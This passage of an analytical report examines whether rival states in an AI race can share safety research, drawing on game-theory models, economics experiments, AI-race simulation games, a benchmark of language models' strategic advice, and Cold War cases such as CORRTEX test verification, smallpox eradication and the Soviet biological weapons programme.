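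The highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They use a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, to measure how reliably a better score brings victory. If the two states' scores differ by *d*, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*))

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the safety benefit. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, public knowledge is the safer option when *m* is below 6 and the more dangerous one above it. At *m* = 6, a state that gave up a tenth of all possible precautions would raise an even chance of winning to about 65%.

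Luck changes the result because it makes cutting corners less rewarding. When the scores are level, small changes strongly affect each state's chance of winning, so well-informed rivals restore their precautions quickly as luck becomes more important. A state that doesn't know its rival's position responds more slowly and may wrongly believe that it is far behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this mistake with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the opposite danger with Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union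 launched in public view in October 1957. The launch made clear that the two countries were closely matched, and the United States launched a satellite four months later.

These cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. The same two countries ran both races in the same years, so it is hard to attribute the difference between the races to what each side knew. The atomic bomb is a better guide to how decisiveness changes over time. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing on nuclear fission. American scientists began to conceal their results as a bomb began to look achievable. If AI follows the same course, openness about progress will become more dangerous as the race nears its end, though governments will probably be less willing to share by then.

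Monitoring can therefore add to the danger as well as expose secrets, because some of the information B needs to detect a defection also shows how capable A's systems are. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information can be more helpful when states can make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour. These helpful and dangerous effects are easier to separate for some kinds of research than for others. A method for testing whether a model can help design a weapon reveals fairly little about A's progress, whereas the scores of A's latest model reveal a lot.

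### Warnings that reveal progress

The risk that shared information will help rivals is especially acute with warnings about new dangers. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing". The warning gave defenders a reason to repair their software, but competitors also learned from it that someone had built a model able to find the flaws.

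*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders but may cause a rival laboratory to speed up. The proof discourages the rival from speeding up, since it shows that rushing is risky. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests that the sender is ahead and that the rival needs to catch up.

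In Ding's numerical example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and a rival speeds up if it thinks a warning is more than 60% likely to have come from one. If laboratories had to publish every finding, the rival would always speed up. When publication is voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often than the others, because they lose three times as much if the rival chases them. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of the others. This brings the rival's belief down to exactly 60%, where it is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings.

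A larger reward produces more warnings but also more racing:

| | Moderate reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced laboratories that report a danger they find** | 18% | 33% |
| **Other laboratories that report one** | 28% | 50% |
| **Warnings after which the rival speeds up** | 61% | 100% |
| **Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points)** | −0.024 | +0.077 |

In Ding's model, warnings always lower the risk of an accident when the sender gets no outside reward for them. A laboratory that reports only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it will stay silent if it expects the rival's response to do more harm than the warning prevents. A's own benefit from safety, which weakens its threats, therefore also limits the damage its warnings can do. Ding notes that this result can fail if a warning protects the sender's own users while the resulting race endangers other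 people. A government that cared mainly about its own citizens could easily be in that position.

Ding's remedy is to add a second channel to defenders that the rival can't see. In the example with the moderate reward, the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up then drops from 61% to 8%, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. This would be harder between states. The United States and China planned their 2026 alert channel to warn each other, so the defender who needs the warning is also the rival who might speed up. A third party could perhaps pass on the repair without revealing who had found the flaw or how, but with only two leading states, the receiver could often guess.

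The direction of the effect also depends on how close the race is. Ding assumes the rival can still catch up. If the lead were out of reach, news of it would discourage the rival from investing, and advanced laboratories would have less reason to hide their findings.

### Whether the receiver can believe it

B may also doubt what A sends. If B thinks a result has a one-in-four chance of being worthless, research worth 4 is worth only 3 to it on average, and the *q* needed to keep B sharing rises from 0.11 to 0.22. If B trusts only 60% of what it gets, *q* must be at least 0.56, so distrust can end the exchange even if neither state has ever lied to the other.

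Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. Suppose state A knows how dangerous a new training technique is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its rival B doesn't. B wants its level of caution to match the true danger. A wants B's caution to be 0.1 higher than that, because A also benefits if B slows down. If B believed whatever number A gave, A would always exaggerate. In the standard model of this problem, which the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, A can credibly tell B only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. This assumes that every level of danger is equally likely and that the harm from a wrong response grows with the square of the error. If A wanted B's caution to exceed the true danger by 0.25 or more, B would do best to ignore A.

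Rivals in a race are likely to be in this situation. A has a reason to tell the truth because both sides fear accidents, but it also has a reason to overstate the danger because it wants to slow B down. B can trust vague warnings more than precise ones, but it can't trust either very much if the race is intense.

If B can check A's evidence, A can't lie outright but can still choose what to show. In theory, this selective disclosure can fail when B knows that A has test results, because B can treat silence as a sign that they are bad. A then reveals any result except the worst, so that B doesn't assume something worse. This reasoning doesn't hold when B doesn't know whether A has found anything. In Ding's example, 20% of evaluations find a danger. A rival that sees a laboratory stay silent still puts the chance that it found one at about 16%, because most silent laboratories have nothing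 to report and most that found a danger also stay silent.

A could also run many tests and send only the successes. A safeguard that works half the time would pass at least one of five independent tests 97% of the time, and B would see a genuine but misleading result. The two states could agree on the tests before either runs them, so that each would notice if the other left out a result. Ding suggests requiring laboratories to log all their evaluations confidentially with an oversight body or outside evaluator. That would expose selective reporting, but rival states would first have to agree on who should hold the logs.

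The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without having paid. B therefore can't judge A's unpublished safety method in advance, and A can't let B examine it without giving it away. The two may fail to agree on an exchange that would benefit both, or they may swap results of very unequal value.

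Repeated exchanges help because B can judge each result after receiving it and then decide what to send in the next round. Starting with results that each state loses little by sharing also gives both time to learn how useful the other's work is. A neutral laboratory could also test both sides' methods and report how well they work without passing on the details. Neither approach fully protects B. A state could build trust with several good but minor results and then send a misleading one when the stakes were high, and a method that worked on the neutral laboratory's models might fail on B's.

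## Controlled experiments and simulation games

The models show when two states could keep sharing research, but under the same conditions both could also keep withholding it, and the models don't predict which will happen. Economists have studied which outcome occurs by paying people to play the same games.

### Why an equilibrium is not enough

In a typical experiment, two people at separate computers repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, earning points that they later exchange for money. After each round, the computer ends the game with a probability that both players know. A 90% chance of another round gives the players the same reason to care about the future as a *δ* of 0.9 gives the states. When a game ends, each player starts a new one with a different partner.

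*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In the seventh game, 49% of players began by cooperating when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it couldn't. Equilibrium theory is therefore better at predicting where cooperation will fail than where it will succeed.

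Some of these experiments used the same payoffs with different values of *δ*. With a player's gain from a round of mutual cooperation set to 1, a player who defected on a cooperating partner gained a further 2.57, and one who cooperated with a defector lost 1.86. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium when *δ* is at least 0.72.

| *δ* | Participants | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | Players who began the seventh game by cooperating |
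|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 94 | No | 15% |
| **0.75** | 158 | Yes | 20% |
| **0.9** | 168 | Yes | 30% |
| **0.95** | 36 | Yes | 60% |

Crossing the threshold made little difference. One reason is that the threshold assumes each player is sure the other will cooperate until someone defects, and real players have doubts. Suppose A believes with probability *p* that B will share until A stops, and otherwise expects B never to share. If B always notices withholding, the smallest *p* at which A should share equals the smallest detection probability *q* in the repeated-game model, or 11% when *v* = 4, *c* = 2 and *δ* = 0.9. If B might fail to notice withholding, *p* × *q* must be at least 0.11 (assuming A can recognise after one round a partner that never shares). A state that thinks its rival is only 50% likely to cooperate therefore needs twice the detection probability that a certain state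 would need. If *v* is only 2.4, a state with that much doubt shouldn't share even if its rival always notices withholding.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that players responded to this risk. By the fifteenth game, 63% began by cooperating when the needed *p* was at most one half, and 20% when it was higher. Cooperation became common only when the needed *p* was well below one half. In one experiment in their survey, Duffy and Ochs used payoffs equivalent to *v* = 4 and *c* = 2, with a *δ* of 0.9. Of the 102 participants in fixed pairs, 70% began the seventh game by cooperating. When Duffy and Ochs changed the partners every round, cooperation fell to about the level expected in a game played only once. The United States and China are more like a fixed pair, since neither can replace the other.

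Two governments setting up their first research exchange have not practised on a series of trial games, so they may respond to good incentives much less than experienced players do. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising *δ* from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Players also learn from their partners, and were 12 percentage points more likely to begin by cooperating if their previous partner had done so.

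In the experiments, many players who know which round is the last cooperate early on and stop near the end, although in theory they should defect from the start. If both states expect the race to finish on a particular date, they might therefore still exchange research, but for a shorter time.

### When players cannot be sure what happened

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), studied what happens when honest players sometimes appear to cheat. They recruited 384 people at Harvard and set the continuation probability (*δ*) of each game at 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended.

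A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8. Without errors, cooperation could have been an equilibrium at all four values. When the computer reversed one choice in eight, cooperation could not be an equilibrium if the partner received only 3 points, and players then cooperated 32% of the time. At the other three values, with the same error rate, they cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time. This supports the prediction that false alarms do the most damage when cooperation brings little benefit. The damage also depended on how common the errors were. When the partner received 8 points, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one choice in sixteen, and 59% when it reversed one in eight.

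Players adapted to the errors by punishing more slowly. In games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before responding. When one choice in eight is reversed, a cooperating partner appears to defect in 12.5% of rounds, but appears to defect twice in a row only 1.6% of the time. A defecting partner appears to defect twice in a row 77% of the time. Waiting for a second defection therefore removes most false alarms, but it gives a defector at least one more round of gains.

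This fits Pearce's argument for acting only on strong evidence, but players may not have accepted his case for severe punishment, since many returned to cooperation after a breakdown. A government could also exploit waiting more deliberately than a student would. A state that withheld its results only every second round would never show two defections in a row. FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded.

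States also have to cope with seeing different evidence. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared games in which players saw each other's choices exactly, saw a shared report that was wrong 10% of the time, or each saw a report that only they could read. The first two arrangements had 134 participants in total, and *δ* was 0.9 in all three. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, 65% of players began the last four games by cooperating under exact monitoring, 73% with shared reports and 61% with private ones.

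Cooperation survived even when neither player knew what the other had seen. But after cooperation broke down, players with private reports were less ready to resume it than players with shared reports. This supports tying suspensions of cooperation to events both states can observe.

Private evidence has to be fairly accurate to sustain cooperation, however. Matsushima and Toyama ran a similar experiment in which the private reports were right either 90% or 60% of the time. About 78% of players cooperated in the first round with the better reports and 44% with the worse ones. The 44% is roughly what Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect in a game with no future rounds, even though *δ* here was 0.967 and the payoffs strongly favoured cooperation. With reports that are right 60% of the time, a player detects 60% of defections but also sees a false report of defection 40% of the time when the partner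 is honest. If a single report of defection ended cooperation for good, and both players were subject to such errors, the repeated-game condition would require a *q* of about 0.62, slightly more than the worse reports provided.

Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti examined whether partners would talk each other out of a punishment that hurts both. Their players could make non-binding agreements before choosing how much effort to put into a joint project. In some games, the possibility of being talked out of punishment should have limited players to medium effort, but they rarely chose it. Players did forgive more often when the same reasoning favoured short punishments. The possibility that two states would agree not to suspend a research exchange as punishment may therefore shorten suspensions more than it limits how much the states share.

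### Punishment and shared danger in groups

Public-goods experiments test whether people contribute when they could free-ride. In 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published one with 112 students in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained. In groups that stayed together, students contributed 38% of their tokens on average. When they could also pay to reduce other members' earnings after seeing each contribution, the average rose to 85%.

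Punishing cost the punisher money, so in theory selfish players shouldn't have done it, especially in the last round. Players punished anyway, which shows that some people will carry out a threat at their own expense. The experiment is weaker evidence that states will, because the students saw every contribution exactly and could not tell in later rounds who had punished them, whereas a state usually knows who has imposed a penalty on it and can retaliate.

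In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran a public goods game with the risk of a shared loss. They gave each student in a group of six €40, and the group had to pay €120 into a common account over ten rounds. If it fell short, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, that every member would lose whatever money they had left. Of the ten groups at each probability, five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

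A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each student would keep, on average, €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. The groups therefore responded to the level of risk, as the contribution models predict. But at the highest risk, half of them still failed, even though success would have left each member with five times as much as they could expect if nobody paid.

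In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in which groups of ten could propose a joint goal and pledge contributions before playing. When the groups knew that catastrophe would strike unless they contributed 150 units, most avoided it. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, they contributed much too little and catastrophe was nearly certain. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made little difference.

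This result is discouraging for AI, where the threshold is also unknown, but it gives states a reason to share research that narrows the range of possible thresholds. A test that showed at what point a system becomes dangerous would help each side protect itself and give both a clearer target to agree on.

### How far students stand in for governments

Participants in Fudenberg and colleagues' study earned $22 on average for about 90 minutes and took an average of 1.3 seconds over each decision. A government might spend months deciding whether to share a result and could put its own security at risk. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that patience, altruism, intelligence, attitudes to risk or training in economics systematically affected cooperation in repeated games. Most cooperation seemed to be strategic. This makes it more plausible that people in government would respond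 to the same incentives, although volunteers in a laboratory differ from each other much less than they differ from a state.

The players also knew things that governments have to guess, including the payoffs, the chance of another round and how often the computer made mistakes. Nobody could use what a partner gave them to put that partner out of the game, and better monitoring didn't expose anyone's secrets. Governments are also made up of people who disagree and leave office. The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often states would share. The direction of the effects is more useful, and it matches the models on most points. Cooperation increased when it was worth more and when another round was more likely, and it fell when signals became very unreliable.

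### Experts playing out an AI race

Games about AI races are closer to the subject but much less controlled. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024 and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, and can keep some of their actions secret. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though those at conferences had 20 to 60. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

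Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. After such an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with large research resources defected. In one game, Microsoft signed a treaty to hold back advanced research until the safety work was complete, then continued the research in secret.

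Safety research suffered from free-riding. Companies close to the most advanced AI often tried to get governments to pay for safety work, or put it off until the end. No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless concluded that joint safety research is worth having even if some states free-ride on it, because some actors have to fund the shared methods. Outcomes were often better when teams shared findings and coordinated research.

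In the games, trust and agreements also often suffered after an American election, particularly when a Republican president replaced a Democrat. The models with two unchanging states leave this problem out. A state's *δ* should therefore account for the chance that the next government will abandon the exchange, even if the race continues.

This evidence is weak. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators who designed and ran the game, decided the results of players' actions and helped write the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The players came mostly from Europe and North America, and those at conferences belonged to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are very concerned about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality.

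Some of the last-minute betrayals may have come from the game format. Players had a limited number of turns and a way to win, and cooperation in laboratory games tends to collapse when people know the end is near. The betrayals would still be relevant if governments came to believe that one side was about to win permanently.

### What language models advise

Officials may also ask AI systems what to do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests 15 language models on 1,535 invented dilemmas in which the model advises one side. An answer counts as correct if it leads to the highest combined payoff. The models gave such answers in 61% of all cases, 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts.

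Individual models differed widely from the average. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, Gemini 3 Pro 9%, DeepSeek V3.2 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Two governments that consulted different models could get opposite advice about the same dispute, and if both followed it, the one that cooperated would lose out. Advice to cooperate nearly every time in a one-off dilemma may therefore be good for the world but bad for the government that takes it, unless the two sides have a way to penalize defection.

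The way an official words the question also affects the models' advice. Adding numerical payoffs to the story lowered the share of jointly best choices by 10.6 percentage points in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken, where each side wants the other to back down but both suffer most if neither does. When the researchers removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. An analyst who reduces a proposed research exchange to a table of payoffs could get more hostile advice than one who describes what is at stake.

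The researchers also told six of the models that the two sides had help in reaching agreement. A trusted mediator who made private recommendations to both sides had the largest effect, raising the share of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points, from 62% to 93%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points on average and backfired in the game of chicken. Models told that the other side would back down often pressed ahead, and the share of cases in which neither side backed down rose from 6% to 38%. A promise of restraint can evidently invite the other side to take advantage of it. The mediator result gives only limited support for using a neutral inspector, because the models were simply told that the mediator was trustworthy, while rival states would have to be convinced.

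None of the models tested is among the leading ones at the end of 2026, and newer models may advise differently. The main scores also come from games in which the same model advised both sides. When different models faced each other, scores were 6 points lower on average, and most of the drop was in the scores of the most cooperative models. Each dilemma had only one round, so the test doesn't show whether a model would tell a government to overlook a missing result, suspend the exchange or start sharing again. The test also included no officials who could reject the advice.

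## Historical cases: rivals who shared safety knowledge, and one who cheated

Students in laboratory experiments and players in simulations risk a few dollars at most. Governments have sometimes taken much larger risks by sharing safety knowledge with rivals whose missiles were aimed at them. Four such cases, and a treaty that one side broke on a huge scale, allow a rough test of the models against real decisions.

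### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from going off until someone enters the right code. The United States wanted these locks on its weapons in Europe, where an unauthorised officer or an ally's soldiers might have seized one. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) outlines a crash programme by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, to fit them. The technology was therefore still new when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs, a transfer that Bucknall and colleagues date to the early 1960s.

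The United States gave up little by sharing, because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. It also had a strong interest in Soviet weapons having locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans or started a war. Its own safety benefit (*e*) therefore probably exceeded the cost (*c*), so it could share without asking for anything back. The Soviet Union made no promise that it could later break.

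It's much less clear that the gift changed anything. Soviet weapons did later have code locks, and when the Soviet Union broke up, Moscow kept control of the codes for the missiles left in Ukraine. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop a general from starting a war, and their engineers could have thought of a lock themselves. Bucknall and colleagues cite the case as an example of a leader sharing technology, but they don't claim that it changed Soviet practice. To show that it did, researchers would need Soviet records of engineers using the American designs. The United States couldn't check from outside because the lock is inside the weapon.

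Even locks on weapons can lead to risk compensation, because a government that trusts them may keep more weapons close to a front line, where they are easier to attack or steal.

### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they didn't ratify the treaty until 1990 because they disagreed about how to verify compliance. Seismologists can estimate the size of a distant explosion from the shaking it causes, but the relationship depends on the rock at the test site. Even after calibration for the site, the estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.3. A permitted test of 150 kilotons might have looked like anything from 115 to 195 kilotons, so a foreign government monitoring it had to risk either false alarms or missed violations.

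Earlier American governments had thought this precise enough, but the Reagan administration disagreed and from 1983 pressed for methods that measure the explosion on site. In its preferred method, CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. The drawback is that a rival's engineers have to work beside a nuclear weapon at a secret site.

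The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how the two sides settled the matter. Weapons scientists joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987, and the governments decided to try the methods together on two real explosions. Both sides measured the explosions on site, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

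In this case, the two sides shared the verification method itself, which made cheating difficult. A team that reported false readings would have had to explain why the other team's instruments gave different ones. Free-riding was also hard, because neither side could test its equipment at the other's site without the other's permission. The situation was close to a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

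The experiment also eased the trade-off between detecting violations and exposing secrets. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said that the two tests had proved CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive, and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. The White House had favoured CORRTEX before the tests began, so it was not a neutral judge. But the two governments did agree on verification terms, and the treaty's ratification is better evidence that both found those terms acceptable.

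Detection alone doesn't explain the timing. The Americans had been promoting on-site measurement for years, but the Soviet government agreed to the experiment only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and relations improved. A model can represent this as a change in how much each side valued an agreement, but it can't predict when a new leader will appear.

Some participants thought the personal contact mattered most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, valued talking to American nuclear physicists more than the monitoring procedures. People who enjoy working together may well overrate that contact. Still, scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together before, and both sides trace their later cooperation to these tests.

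### A club of reactor operators

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, nuclear companies in other countries had to deal with both fallout and a frightened public. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that 150 organisations running nuclear plants in 31 countries had met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They wanted to prevent accidents and improve the industry's image. WANO writes in its history that Chernobyl made clear that an event at one plant affected every plant. Each operator therefore had a strong interest in the safety of foreign reactors.

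According to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, many of WANO's programmes copied those of an institute that the American nuclear industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. WANO's members report their operating experience to a shared database and send experts to review one another's plants. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* describes these peer reviews as the main way members share what they know.

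Only WANO members get access to its database and reviewers. Joining is voluntary, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past* notes that members commit to particular standards and other obligations.

An operator that admits a fault risks embarrassment and perhaps trouble with its regulator. WANO reduces this risk through confidentiality. Tom Mitchell, its outgoing chairman, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* that WANO works best when operators can speak to each other openly and directly. But confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the reviews improve safety.

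A member could cheat by hiding faults from the reviewers. Experts who run similar reactors should notice bad maintenance or careless staff, but they may not notice a false document. Tokyo Electric Power, a Japanese member, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety inspection records for years. A tip from a man who had inspected its reactors for a contractor prompted the investigation. In 2011, three reactors at the company's Fukushima plant melted down after a tsunami. Expelling such a member would make little sense, because its reactors would keep running without the club's help.

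The club has nevertheless lasted. It has centres in Atlanta and Moscow and is setting up another in Shanghai, and its members run about 460 reactors. Mitchell said it had stayed united through the war in Ukraine, in which Russian forces occupied a nuclear plant. He was praising his own organisation to an industry news service, but surviving such a war is still impressive. It helps that the members are mostly electricity companies that don't compete across borders, so a Russian operator loses nothing when an American reactor becomes safer.

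### Eradicating smallpox

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, because a single country where the disease survived could reinfect all the others. In 1958, the Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov called on the World Health Organization (WHO) to attempt eradication. The Soviet Union had wiped out the disease at home by 1936 but still had hundreds of imported cases a year, many across its borders with Iran and Afghanistan. The Soviet Union promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

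The United States had even more to gain financially. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history (Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues, 1988), puts the cost of protecting the country against smallpox at about $150 million in 1968. Most of that went on vaccination, which also killed nine people that year. International contributions to the campaign from 1967 to 1979 totaled $98 million, so the United States would have saved money even if it had paid the whole amount.

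Yet for seven years the United States did very little. Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that Washington was already paying for a malaria campaign that the Soviet Union had no part in, and that the smallpox proposal was a Soviet attempt to take the lead in international health. American officials thought the Soviets could show their goodwill by supporting the malaria campaign. WHO's smallpox programme had a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field.

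President Johnson changed course in 1965. By then the malaria campaign was failing, experts had come to see smallpox as an easier target, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* adds that both powers were looking for practical ways to improve relations while still showing off their strengths. Eradication would have saved money before 1965 too. The delay came partly from doubt that it could succeed and partly from reluctance to help a rival's project. The models would treat that reluctance as a weight on relative gains (*r*).

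From 1967, the two countries divided the work. The United States gave about $25 million directly and lent staff, including Donald Henderson, who ran the programme from Geneva. The Soviet Union provided nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses used in the eradication effort. The official accounts value Soviet contributions from 1967 to 1979 at only $8.8 million, but Fenner and colleagues' *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* notes that donors mostly priced vaccine at $10 to $16 per thousand doses, while industrialised countries spent $30 to $40 to make it. At that cost, 1.7 billion doses would be worth $51 million to $68 million. Some of those doses were given before 1967, and Soviet production may have been cheaper, but the accounts clearly understate the Soviet contribution.

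A donor could have cheated by sending weak vaccine, but WHO had independent laboratories test donated batches. In 1969, researchers found that heating vaccine at 100°C for an hour could replace a four-week heat test. When Soviet vaccine had quality problems, Henderson dealt with them privately to avoid embarrassing the Soviet government. This meant he could correct a failure without deciding whether it was deliberate.

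A country could also have hidden its cases, as Somalia did. Henderson told Voice of America (2009) that his reports from there came from the Russian embassy, so a rival's diplomats helped him learn what a third country was hiding. Smallpox was unusually easy to monitor. Almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, no animal carried it, and vaccination left a scar that inspectors could count. International commissions later visited 63 countries, at least two years after the last known case in each area, and asked for more work where they found the evidence inadequate.

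The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977. Manela credits much of the cooperation to mid-level officials whom their political leaders largely left alone. Dmitry Venediktov, who led the Soviet delegation, told Henderson that his side had "checked you out" and found him honest. Venediktov could promise vaccine for only one year at a time, so either side could have stopped at short notice. WHO also helped by taking credit that neither superpower would have given the other. Henderson remembered only one real failure, when a Soviet colleague refused to let the final report mention the dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela found in the archives that the relationship was more fragile than Henderson remembered.

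The Soviet government kept its promises on vaccine while preparing to use smallpox in war, and none of the campaign's checks could reveal this. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta analysed samples for the campaign. Sandakhchiev, who directed a Siberian institute that belonged to the secret Soviet weapons programme, recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each country suspected the other of using such research for weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official of that programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that the Soviet military had made a weapon from a smallpox strain collected in India.

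### A treaty without inspections

In November 1969, the United States announced that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had proposed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Americans and Soviets negotiated a final text that left out the on-site inspections and the ban on research in the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

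At the end of 1971, as the treaty was taking shape, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them belonging to a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war approached.

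The convention required each side to give up a weapon in return for the other's restraint, not to share research. The United States had already given up its weapons without asking for anything in return. It could hardly threaten to resume a programme it had judged not worth having, so the Soviet Union had little to lose if it was caught cheating.

The Soviet Union also had little chance of being caught. Vaccine factories and biological weapons factories use much of the same equipment and look alike from outside. In 1979, anthrax killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Firm evidence came only when the director of a Soviet research institute defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty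 took effect. In the repeated-game model with yearly rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, a 14-year lag deters cheating only if a state's loss from keeping the agreement is less than 23% of its gain from its partner's cooperation.

Even then, detection didn't end the programme. American and British leaders and diplomats raised it with the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. According to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, when Alibek brought a Soviet deputy foreign minister the official reply to one complaint, the minister told him that "none of what is written here is true". Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in place. Russia agreed that year to open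 its military laboratories to visits, then let the talks drag on until they collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to visits in 2014.

These events fit poorly with any model that treats a state as a single player. Military officials lied to the Soviet leadership as well as to foreigners, and two successive leaders were unwilling or unable to shut the programme down. A future government could likewise sign a safety agreement in good faith and fail to make its own agencies comply.

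The Americans may have weakened the treaty. Even after President Nixon ended the American programme, a double agent was feeding Soviet intelligence the false story that it continued in secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas thought this might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States was cheating. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the false story had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The story never appears in the Soviet leadership's papers, but the ones he cites date from 1986 to 1992 and can't show what leaders believed in 1971.

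American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work. This gave foreigners access that diplomacy had not, and they could confirm what the sites were doing. The Russian defence ministry's laboratories remained closed to them. Paying a rival to become safer can evidently also buy some verification, at least where the rival needs the money and no longer values the secret.

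### How well the models fit

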